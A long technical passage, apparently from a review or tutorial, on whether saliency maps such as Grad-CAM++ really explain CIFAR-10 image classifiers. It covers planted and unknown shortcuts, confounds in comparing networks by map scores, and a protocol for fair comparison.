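Even if the map is right and the output does depend on the pixels over a ship's hull, the network may not be using the hull as a person would. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest sets of pixels that keep a CIFAR-10 network at least 99% confident. Their program masks one pixel at a time with the dataset's average colour, always choosing the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least.

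These sets contained less than 5% of the pixels on average, or about 50 out of 1,024. They look like scattered coloured dots. When Carter and colleagues kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every test image, a ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of the images correctly, almost the same as with full images, and was slightly more confident. Four people who tried to classify 100 such images averaged 19.2%. They did better than the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because blue dots suggest an airplane, a ship or a bird.

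Each cell of a 4×4 Grad-CAM++ map covers 64 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, so a whole set of 50 pixels would fit under a single bright cell. The map could look the same whether the network responded to the shape of a ship's hull or to a few dozen pixels on it.

The finding has the same weaknesses as removal scores, since the masked images are unlike the training data and pixels that are sufficient for a classification are not necessarily the ones the network used. The search also seems to find quirks of one trained network, since a second ResNet-18 of the same design classified the pixel sets found for the first with only 25.8% accuracy.

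Carter and colleagues reply that the dots are real patterns in CIFAR-10. New networks that they trained only on the 5% sets reached 95.0% accuracy on the corresponding test sets, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on random 5% sets. This result does not settle the matter, because the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels in every image, including the test images, so the choice itself may reveal the prediction. A new network that had only learned to read that prediction would be about as accurate as the original, as these networks were. Rong and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 images successfully from masks alone, which makes this explanation more plausible.

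Even so, the experiment shows that these networks can classify an image with high confidence without anything a person would recognise as a ship. Adversarial training does not necessarily prevent this, since Carter and colleagues found similar sets for a network trained that way. They also warn against methods designed to produce maps that agree with human expectations, because a faithful explanation of such a network should look like nonsense. Grad-CAM++ does not directly aim to match human expectations, but its coarse grid and smooth enlargement turn any evidence into a soft blob, and a person who sees that blob over a ship will assume the network used the ship.

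A finer map would still show only a location in the image. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from a series of experiments in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* that the maps contain too little information to explain a network's accuracy, how its classes relate to one another, or what happens when someone modifies the image. Two networks whose maps both highlight a ship's hull may therefore fail on different images.

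### Planted cues that maps exposed

The evidence so far is mostly unfavourable, but heat maps have correctly exposed some shortcuts. In an example on CIFAR-10, Birchfield trained a small network to distinguish cats from automobiles, with 300 training images per class. He then trained another network on the same images after adding a white 5×5-pixel marker to the top left corner of every automobile. For both networks, he counted how often the map's highest value fell exactly on the marker's position.

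| Network | Test images | Accuracy (%) | Peak on the spot, pixel gradients (%) | Peak on the spot, Grad-CAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 86.5 | – | – |
| Ordinary | Marked | 83.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with markers | Clean | 63.0 | 56 | 92 |
| Trained with markers | Marked | 98.0 | 96 | 100 |

The ordinary network is a good control because it received the same marked images. Its maps never peaked on the marker, so the difference between the networks' maps came from what the networks had learned, not from Grad-CAM highlighting any bright square.

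More surprisingly, Grad-CAM's map peaked in the corner for 92% of the clean images, which had no marker there. Birchfield takes this to mean that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the cue is absent. That is reasonable if the map is meant to show where the network looks for evidence, but odd if it is meant to show what supported the answer for a particular image. Either way, someone who knew nothing about the marker and looked through a hundred of these maps would probably notice that nearly all of them peaked in the same corner.

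Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) used more difficult pictures in *SPADE*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 to predict a chosen wrong class when an emoji, called a trojan patch, was pasted onto a photograph. For example, the network predicted "goose" for a picture of a fox with a heart pasted onto it. They varied the patch's position during training. A good map of the fox picture should highlight the heart, since little else in the picture suggests a goose.

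The SPADE test scored each map by the probability that a random pixel inside the patch ranks above a random pixel outside it, which is 50% for a random map. Ten ordinary methods averaged 91.0% over 111 pictures, and Guided Grad-CAM scored highest, at 98.0%. SPADE removes the connections a particular picture does not need before making the map, and this raised the average to 96.6%. The test did not include plain Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++.

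Even with an average of 91%, maps can highlight much more than the patch. A patch that covers 1% of a 224×224 photograph has about 500 pixels. At 91%, about 4,500 pixels outside the patch rank above a typical pixel inside it, which is nine times the patch's area. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues show such a case, in which the map without SPADE highlights the heart but also much of the fox.

The two best ordinary methods in this test were Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the same two that failed the randomisation tests. One explanation, based on Yona and Greenfeld's argument, is that these methods do respond to the network when the task requires it. Another is that an emoji has sharp edges and strong colours, so a method that mainly traces conspicuous details will highlight it whichever network is used. Maps of the same patched pictures from a network without the trojan, like those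 from Birchfield's ordinary network, would help decide between these explanations.

### Cues that the investigator doesn't know about

In all these experiments, the researchers had planted the cue themselves, so they had pictures that contained it, knew where it was, and could score the maps against the right answer. Someone who wants to find out what a CIFAR-10 network uses has no such pictures and no known cue to score the maps against.

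Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied that situation with X-ray images of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as dependent on the cue only if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal only if this happened less than 10% of the time. They tested heat maps from pixel gradients, two refinements of these, and guided backpropagation, but not from Grad-CAM or its relatives.

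When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, the maps highlighted it, but they also highlighted it for normal networks. The table gives the similarity between each method's maps for the dog photographs and an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Network that depends on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
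| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With pixel gradients, the map matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored the tag, so someone who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about which of the two networks they had. The false alarms were less severe on the X-rays. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

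For an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of both networks on images without it. They argue that if the two sets of maps are similar, the user will have no warning. On the hand X-rays with the tag, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, but only between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. So the maps did differ, and these figures alone do not support the conclusion that the methods fail. In practice, a user has only one network and no normal copy to compare it with. Even with a normal copy, the two networks can differ for many reasons unrelated to a tag.

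Their experiment with 200 people is therefore more informative. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and some had been warned about possible false cues. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the network that relied on such a cue a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only its predictions. The maps made them a little more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. With a warning, the median for SmoothGrad was still 3. The median was below 3 only for people who had been warned and saw a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a network relies on a named concept.

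*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Its conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment on people, since a calculation may detect differences between two networks' maps that a person looking at only one network's maps would miss.

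The successes differ from the failures mainly in whether the investigator knew what to look for. But the tag in Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse pictures was a real cue that nobody had planted for the experiment, and the heat map highlighted it. It helped that the tag was small, had nothing to do with horses, and was always in the same corner, as was Birchfield's marker. A cue that always appears in the same place should also show up in an average of the maps over many pictures. Rao and colleagues average maps this way to find systematic faults in the methods, and a researcher could do the same for each CIFAR-10 class in a few minutes.

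The shortcuts one would most expect on CIFAR-10, such as using blue water to recognize ships, are hard to identify on a map. The water covers a large and variable part of the picture, surrounds the ship, and shares cells of the coarse map with it, so a bright region over the waterline could mean that the network uses the hull, the water or both. Someone can also deliberately train a network to give misleading maps while it continues to classify well.

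Simpler checks can also reveal shortcuts without a map. In the marker experiment, the second network's accuracy fell from 98% on marked images to 63% on clean ones, which was enough to reveal the shortcut. Chiu and colleagues' finding about background colour on CIFAR-10 didn't require heat maps either. But someone has to suspect the background before running these checks, and heat maps are probably most useful for suggesting such suspicions. If the Grad-CAM++ maps for "ship" repeatedly highlight the water, the researcher can recolour the water in a few hundred pictures, make an equally large change to the background of other classes as a control, and count how many predictions change.

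## Comparing networks by their scores

The claim that network A is more interpretable than network B usually rests on one number per network, such as a mean sparseness of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. Those numbers can differ even if both networks recognise ships by the same parts of the picture. The simplest cause is a difference in map grid, because sparseness cannot exceed 0.75 on a 4×4 grid or 0.5 on a 2×2 grid. Input size can also differ. In the NObSP benchmark, ResNet-18 received CIFAR-10 pictures at 32×32 pixels and the other networks received them at 128×128, so a difference between its score and theirs cannot be attributed to design alone.

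Readers can see those two differences in the settings, but differences in confidence, robustness to corrupted images, training length and random seed are easier to miss.

### Confidence and tolerance of damaged pictures

Insertion and deletion scores are areas under curves of confidence, so they depend on how confident the network was to begin with. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, measured how much this matters. They ran nine heat-map methods, including CAM and Grad-CAM but not Grad-CAM++, on 12 ImageNet networks. Five were trained normally, five had the same designs but were trained adversarially, and two were trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered images. For each design, they used 2,000 images that both the ordinary and the adversarially trained version classified correctly.

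The adversarially trained networks scored better on deletion and the ordinary networks scored better on insertion, whichever type of method made the maps. Adversarial training had made the networks less confident (0.56 on average for ResNet-50, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary version), which lowers the whole curve, so the quality of the maps probably had little to do with the difference in scores. Across networks, mean confidence and mean deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88.

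Suppose hiding patches reduces both ResNet-50s' confidence in the same proportions, so that the area under each network's curve is 20% of its starting confidence for deletion and 70% for insertion. The ordinary network then scores 0.18 on deletion and 0.62 on insertion, and the adversarially trained one scores 0.11 and 0.39. The adversarially trained network scores better on deletion, where lower is better, and the ordinary network scores better on insertion, where higher is better, even though their maps are equally good.

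Confidence can change even without retraining. In the earlier softmax example, halving all the class scores would reduce the network's confidence in ship from 78% to 41% without changing any of its answers. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using insertion and deletion to compare networks with different confidence levels, which seems right for the raw areas.

Dividing each curve by its starting value corrects for differences in scale, but not for how robust each network is to damaged images. Many training recipes blank out random squares of the training images. The confidence of a network trained this way will probably drop less when a removal test covers a patch, so its score will look worse even if its maps rank the patches just as well.

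Removing patches in random order gives a baseline for each network. Suppose network A's relative confidence falls by 0.60 on average when patches are removed in the order set by its map and by 0.50 when the order is random, while network B's falls by 0.45 and 0.20. A has the higher region-deletion score, but its maps add only 0.10 to the drop from random removal, and B's add 0.25. This comparison is still imperfect because A has less room to improve on random removal.

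### Accuracy and length of training

Maps also change as a network learns. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny (a newer convolutional design) from scratch on each of three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They saved each network at ten stages of training, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%, and scored the Grad-CAM maps of all 90 versions.

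VGG16's maps became much more concentrated as its accuracy rose. ResNet50 showed the same trend more weakly, and ConvNeXt showed no clear trend. By this measure, a VGG16 that stopped training early would look less interpretable than a fully trained one. But the maps of VGG16 and ResNet50 also became less stable under small changes to the image, so a researcher who measured stability would reach the opposite conclusion. Göller and colleagues write in their abstract that stability improved with training for the more complex designs, which does not fit their Grad-CAM results for ResNet50. Faithfulness correlation showed no consistent trend, but it works poorly on coarse maps.

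VGG16 had the most concentrated maps of the three designs, and Göller and colleagues suggest that more complex designs rely on more widely distributed features. VGG16's finer map grid may be part of the reason. The study used the last convolutional layer of each network. At the training size of 512×512 pixels, that layer has a 32×32 grid in VGG16 and a 16×16 grid in the other two, so a highlighted cell in VGG16 covers a quarter of the area of one in ResNet50.

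In this study, accuracy and training time rose together, so either could explain the trend. A much larger experiment in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (Chou, 2026) helps to separate them. Chou trained 450 copies of a small transformer on ImageNet for 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training set), using 30 ways of cropping the training images and three seeds for each combination of cropping and training length.

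Networks trained for longer produced maps with lower entropy, which means the maps were more concentrated. This held for pixel gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. Cropping did not affect entropy, but it affected accuracy enough that some networks trained for 300 epochs reached only about 77.4%, below the 78.8% of the best networks trained for 150. Training length therefore seems to explain the entropy better than accuracy does. Another 72 runs with a different optimiser mostly showed the same pattern, for which Chou has no theoretical explanation.

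The result may not carry over unchanged to convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, especially since ConvNeXt showed no clear trend. Still, concentration is likely to differ somewhat between a ResNet trained for 200 epochs and one trained by a procedure that takes seconds, because of training time alone.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has perhaps the best reputation of any method for making networks more interpretable. This reputation comes from pixel gradients, which tend to look like noise for ordinary networks but often trace the object for networks that are hard to fool.

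Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to explain the effect by measuring the alignment between a picture and its gradient map. If $x$ is the picture, written as a list of pixel values, and $g$ is the gradient of the predicted class's score at those pixels, then

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

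For the simplest linear classifier with two classes, this number is exactly the size of the smallest change to the picture that flips the answer, so a more robust classifier must have a better-aligned map. Real networks are not linear, but median alignment still rose with median robustness on handwritten digits and on ImageNet. (The networks became more robust through a penalty on large gradients, not through adversarial training.)

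Etmann and colleagues warn against treating alignment as the same thing as interpretability. For example, a map that copies the picture pixel for pixel has the highest possible alignment with it, but can be made without running the network.

The benefit of adversarial training also seems to depend on the type of map. Nourelahi and colleagues scored their maps with the pointing game and with a test of whether a box drawn from the map overlaps the object's box with an IoU above 0.5. The adversarially trained networks did significantly better on both with three pixel-gradient methods. There was no significant difference with CAM, Grad-CAM, or methods that mask parts of the picture. So someone who used pixel gradients would report that adversarial training makes networks more interpretable, while someone who used Grad-CAM on the same networks would not.

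In the most relevant study on CIFAR-10, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) also used pixel gradients. They trained one ResNet in the ordinary way, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and an added layer that blurs the early feature maps. They scored each network's saliency maps on 1,000 test images that all three classified correctly. Their second method, integrated gradients, averages the pixel gradients along a path from a black image to the real one and multiplies the result by the pixel values.

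| CIFAR-10 result | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Gini index, pixel gradients | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gini index, integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ROAD area, pixel gradients (high is good) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ROAD area, integrated gradients (high is good) | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Output-side instability, pixel gradients (low is good) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
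| Output-side instability, integrated gradients (low is good) | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |

Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated and improved the removal score, but it lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the picture. But the output-side score, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's class scores, got worse. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps of adversarially trained networks can fluctuate while the output hardly changes.

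A less worrying explanation is that adversarial training shrinks the change in the class scores more than the change in the map, which would make the ratio worse even though the map has also become steadier. This training teaches a network to keep its output steady when the picture changes slightly. The better stability under noise is consistent with this explanation.

The differences are also small, and the tables don't show how much the scores vary between training runs. For integrated gradients with blurring, instability is 4.36 in the main results but 4.16 in a later table, for what should be the same network. That gap is larger than the improvement from 4.48 to 4.36 attributed to blurring in the main results. The increase in the Gini index is much more credible because it is large.

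Bhusal and colleagues also showed pixel-gradient maps from the three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience. The images came from CIFAR-10 and a clothing dataset. The students rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they trusted the classification based on the map. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with blurring. The ordinary networks were the most accurate but received the least trust, which is a good reason to treat such ratings as measures of how a map looks.

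#### Why the gradient maps become sparse

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace the concentration to the type of attack used in training. The usual attack may change every pixel by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier with weight $w_i$ on pixel $i$, the most damage such an attack can do to the class score is

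$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \sum_i w_i \delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

because the attacker moves each pixel as far as allowed in whichever direction hurts. Training against this attack therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which for a linear classifier are also its gradients. Penalties of this kind are well known for pushing weights to exactly zero.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels carry the same evidence, but the second at only 80% of the strength, and the classifier needs $w_1 + 0.8w_2 = 1$. The penalty from adversarial training is smallest when the first pixel has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of 0. A penalty on the sum of squares would instead give weights of about 0.61 and 0.49. Adversarial training therefore produces one bright pixel and the sum-of-squares penalty produces two, although both classifiers rely on the same evidence.

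Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the data and the network grow and the attacks shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible. Among all classifiers with that accuracy, it has the smallest combination of average absolute gradient and a measure of complexity. The proof covers a close relative of adversarial training that is equivalent to adversarial training only for some ways of measuring error.

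Experiments suggest that the explanation applies more widely. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds for each attack size. Training against stronger attacks produced sparser gradients, with little variation between seeds. Even weak attacks, which left accuracy about the same, made the gradients noticeably sparser. Training against attacks limited by their total squared size did not increase the Hoyer measure of sparsity. The sparsity of the maps therefore depends on how the trainer measures attack size, so sparse maps are weak evidence that the network has learned something easier to understand.

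The same reasoning helps explain why Grad-CAM maps did not improve. The penalty acts on gradients at the pixels. In a ResNet with global average pooling, the gradients that Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use are the same in every cell of a channel, so the pattern of bright cells comes from the activations, which the penalty affects only indirectly.

### Pruning

Pruning removes a network's smallest weights, usually in several rounds with more training after each. A network with fewer weights might rely on fewer parts of the picture.

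Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, tested this with a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They removed up to 70% of the weights in rounds, resetting the remaining weights to their starting values and retraining after each round. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%. The Gini index rose with light pruning and peaked at around 10% of weights removed for pixel gradients and 20% for integrated gradients. The ROAD score was highest at 20% for pixel gradients and at 50–70% for integrated gradients.

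Suwal and colleagues also used CRAFT, a method that extracts recurring visual patterns from a network's activations, on the "parachute" class. With light pruning, the patterns still showed canopies and sky, but from 30% pruning onwards they increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures. Suwal and colleagues conclude that moderate pruning helps and heavy pruning hurts. This conclusion fits the patterns for that class better than it fits the integrated-gradients scores.

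In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) worked with larger networks and included Grad-CAM. They pruned two ResNets and two transformers trained on ImageNet, then measured how much of each map's importance fell inside object outlines from PASCAL VOC 2012. They looked for "sweet spots", where accuracy and overlap both improve. ResNet-18 had one with 15% of its weights removed, and ResNet-50 with 25.8%. The Swin transformer had a partial sweet spot at 50%, and the other transformer had none.

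The two studies agree that removing roughly 10–25% of the weights can slightly improve a ResNet's scores, but they disagree about heavy pruning. Cassano and colleagues found that, for ResNets, overlap stayed the same or rose while accuracy fell, so a badly damaged network could look at least as interpretable as the original. The earlier studies they review also conflict. One found that Grad-CAM maps shifted from the object to the background as pruning increased, and another found that light pruning helped VGG while heavy pruning harmed it. A third, which used a different kind of score, found no significant relationship for GoogLeNet.

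The sweet spots may be partly luck. Suppose pruning had no real effect, and accuracy and two overlap scores each had an independent, even chance of being slightly above the unpruned network's values. All three would rise together at one pruning level in eight. Over ten independent levels, the chance of finding at least one sweet spot would be $1 - (7/8)^{10}$, or 74%. The true figure would differ because real scores and levels are not independent. A sweet spot should recur in several separately trained networks before anyone relies on it.

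### Training a network for better maps

Some training recipes try to improve the maps directly. *A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients* (Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a penalty that pulls a network's pixel gradients towards those of guided backpropagation, which look cleaner. Guided backpropagation is a questionable target because its maps hardly changed when the network's weights were scrambled in the randomisation tests.

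They trained on CIFAR-100, which has the same picture size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and included Grad-CAM++ in the evaluation.

| Grad-CAM++ on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, with penalty | MobileNet-V2, ordinary | MobileNet-V2, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 73.42 | 72.86 | 59.43 | 62.36 |
| Average drop (low is good) | 31.40 | 29.78 | 45.98 | 40.76 |
| Increase in confidence (high is good) | 28.47 | 29.60 | 24.10 | 26.46 |
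| Insertion (high is good) | 58.61 | 58.90 | 44.72 | 45.51 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 17.05 | 17.22 | 14.76 | 14.92 |

Most scores improved a little, but deletion got slightly worse. The larger improvement in average drop came with a gain of nearly three points in accuracy, so the maps may have improved simply because MobileNet-V2 had become a better classifier.

Another table in the same paper suggests how much of this could be noise. It gives Grad-CAM results for ResNet-18 with eight strengths of the penalty, from 0.001 to 10. Average drop was 30.16 without the penalty. At strengths of 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075 it was 30.53, 30.10 and 28.09, and even at 10 it was 29.28. A real effect would be unlikely to vary this erratically between neighbouring strengths. Torres Figueroa and colleagues chose 0.0075, the setting with the best average drop, and reported an improvement of 2.07 points. The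 average improvement over all eight settings was 0.93.

The Grad-CAM++ paper contains a related experiment on CIFAR-10. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a large network, the teacher, and then a student with about a third as many weights. They trained the student both to predict the correct labels and to match the teacher's heat maps, by penalizing the squared difference between the two networks' maps for the same class.

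| What the student learned from | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 6.78 |
| Labels and Grad-CAM++ maps | 6.74 |
| Labels and Grad-CAM maps | 6.86 |
| Labels and the teacher's probabilities | 5.68 |
| Labels, probabilities and Grad-CAM++ maps | 5.56 |
| Labels, probabilities and Grad-CAM maps | 5.80 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that a teacher's explanations can improve a student and that Grad-CAM++ does this better than Grad-CAM. But the fall in error from 6.78% to 6.74% is only four of the 10,000 test images. If accuracy varies between runs by the 0.14 percentage points that Jordan measured, two runs typically differ by about 0.2 points, five times the improvement. The teacher's probabilities alone prevented 110 errors, which is probably a real effect. Adding Grad-CAM++ maps to them prevented twelve more, which is also well within the variation between runs.

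The effect was much larger in a further experiment on PASCAL VOC 2007, where mean average precision rose from 0.31 to 0.42. The teacher in that experiment had already been trained on ImageNet, so its maps may have given the student information about object locations that was hard to learn from the smaller dataset. That would be useful, but it would not make the student more interpretable. A student trained to copy maps will also produce maps like the teacher's partly because training rewarded the resemblance, so high scores for those maps are weaker evidence of which parts of an image the student uses.

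### Another copy of the same network

Many of these comparisons require knowing how much the score changes when someone trains the same design again. It can change enormously, as Bang and colleagues found with their three copies of the smile network. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) also reports considerable differences between the maps of two independently trained InceptionV3 networks.

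Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found more stability. They trained networks to predict people's authenticity ratings of 1,367 AI-generated images, with ten versions of each design. Excluding the VGG networks, which mostly tracked image quality, versions of the same design typically produced consistent maps. Agreement between designs was generally weak, even when the designs predicted the ratings equally well. However, the researchers kept the pretrained convolutional layers fixed, so only the final layers differed between versions. All ten versions of a design therefore had identical feature maps for a given image, and Grad-CAM could differ only in how it weighted those feature maps. Maps from networks trained from scratch will probably differ more.

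Using many images does not make up for having few networks, though researchers sometimes try this. Suppose someone trains five CIFAR-10 networks with recipe A and five with recipe B, changing only the seed within each recipe, and measures the share of each map's importance that falls on the object. Each network's score is the mean over the same 1,000 images.

| Seed | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
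| 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.44 |

A leads by 0.03. If the share has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images, and the researcher treats all 5,000 scores per recipe as independent, the standard error of the difference is $0.2\sqrt{2/5000} = 0.004$. The lead is then 7.5 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.022 to 0.038, which would look like overwhelming evidence for A.

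But only the five means in each column are independent observations about the recipe, because the 1,000 scores from one network all depend on what that network happened to learn. The standard deviations of these means are 0.037 and 0.041, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(0.037^2 + 0.041^2)/5} = 0.025$. With five networks per recipe, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.09. The data are compatible with A being better, with no difference, and with B being slightly better.

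More images would hardly help. If $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation between networks, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation between images, $R$ the number of networks and $N$ the number of images for each, the standard error of a recipe's mean is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_n^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{RN}}$$

If the standard deviation of the scores is $\sigma_n = 0.04$ between networks and $\sigma_i = 0.2$ between images, then with five networks, going from 1,000 images to all 10,000 reduces the standard error of the mean score from 0.0181 to 0.0179. Training five more networks and still using 1,000 images reduces it to 0.0128.

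A researcher who trained only one network per recipe could not reliably tell which recipe is better. Of the 25 possible pairs with one network from each column, A leads in 18, B leads in six, and one is a tie. The researcher would need about 27 networks per recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03. At five minutes each, the 54 networks would take four and a half hours to train.

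If a company has two finished networks and wants to know which has the higher average score, images are the right unit, and 1,000 of them are enough for a precise answer. But the result doesn't show that the better network's training recipe would score higher again if new networks were trained with both recipes.

### A protocol for CIFAR-10

A fair comparison of two recipes or designs needs at least the following steps.

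1. **Use the same kind of layer and the same map grid.** For two CIFAR-10 ResNets, that means the output of the last block, after the ReLU, on a 4×4 grid. The software, normalisation and enlargement should also be the same. If the grids differ, averaging the finer map down to the coarser grid makes concentration scores more comparable, though the layers may still do different jobs.

2. **Report accuracy, mean confidence and training length next to every score.** If two recipes differ in accuracy, comparing saved versions with similar accuracy is a useful extra check. A researcher can also rescale the class scores to equalise confidence before a removal test, but only after making the maps, because Grad-CAM++ maps depend on the scale of the class scores.

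3. **Score only images that all the networks classify correctly, and explain the correct class.** The cost is that the harder pictures drop out. With ten networks at 95% accuracy, about 60% of the images would remain if the errors were independent. More will remain in practice, because networks tend to fail on the same pictures. The report should give the share that remains and the results on all images too.

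4. **Train several networks per recipe with different seeds.** Average over images within each network first, then compare the networks' means. Five per recipe is enough to reveal a large difference and to estimate how many more a small one would require.

5. **Score maps that contain no learned information.** An untrained copy of each design shows how much of the score comes from the architecture. If A scores 0.50 and its untrained copy 0.45, while B scores 0.40 and its copy 0.25, most of A's score was there before training. Looking at the maps is no substitute, since Adebayo and colleagues found that visual inspection did not distinguish networks with similar structures but very different weights.

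Removal tests need a slightly different baseline, because an untrained network has no meaningful confidence for the test to reduce. The researcher can use the untrained network's maps to choose which regions to hide from the trained one. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) reports that maps from a fully randomised network scored slightly better than random noise on deletion, so noise alone is too weak a baseline.

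The other essential baseline is a blob in the centre of every picture. According to Nourelahi and colleagues, such a blob scores about 52% on a standard ImageNet localisation test, and CIFAR-10 subjects are often central too. Random channel weights are another good control. *Using deep learning for predicting cleansing quality of colon capsule endoscopy images* (2026) includes this control, called Random-CAM, alongside Grad-CAM++ in a study of pruned networks, although its example scores cover only two images.

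6. **Use scores of different kinds and keep them separate.** Since removal scores often disagree with one another, a study should include at least one concentration score, one overlap score and two removal scores with different ways of hiding regions. In Nourelahi and colleagues' comparison, AlexNet was the best design on deletion and the worst on both localisation tests. Its average rank over all four tests was the worst of the five designs, which hides its first place on deletion.

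7. **Show the full distribution of image scores for each network.** One network might put half of each map's importance on the object in every picture, while another puts 90% there in half the pictures and 10% in the rest. Both average 0.5, but the second may be using a shortcut in the low-scoring half. A plot of all the scores would reveal that group of pictures, and the researcher could then look at what they have in common.
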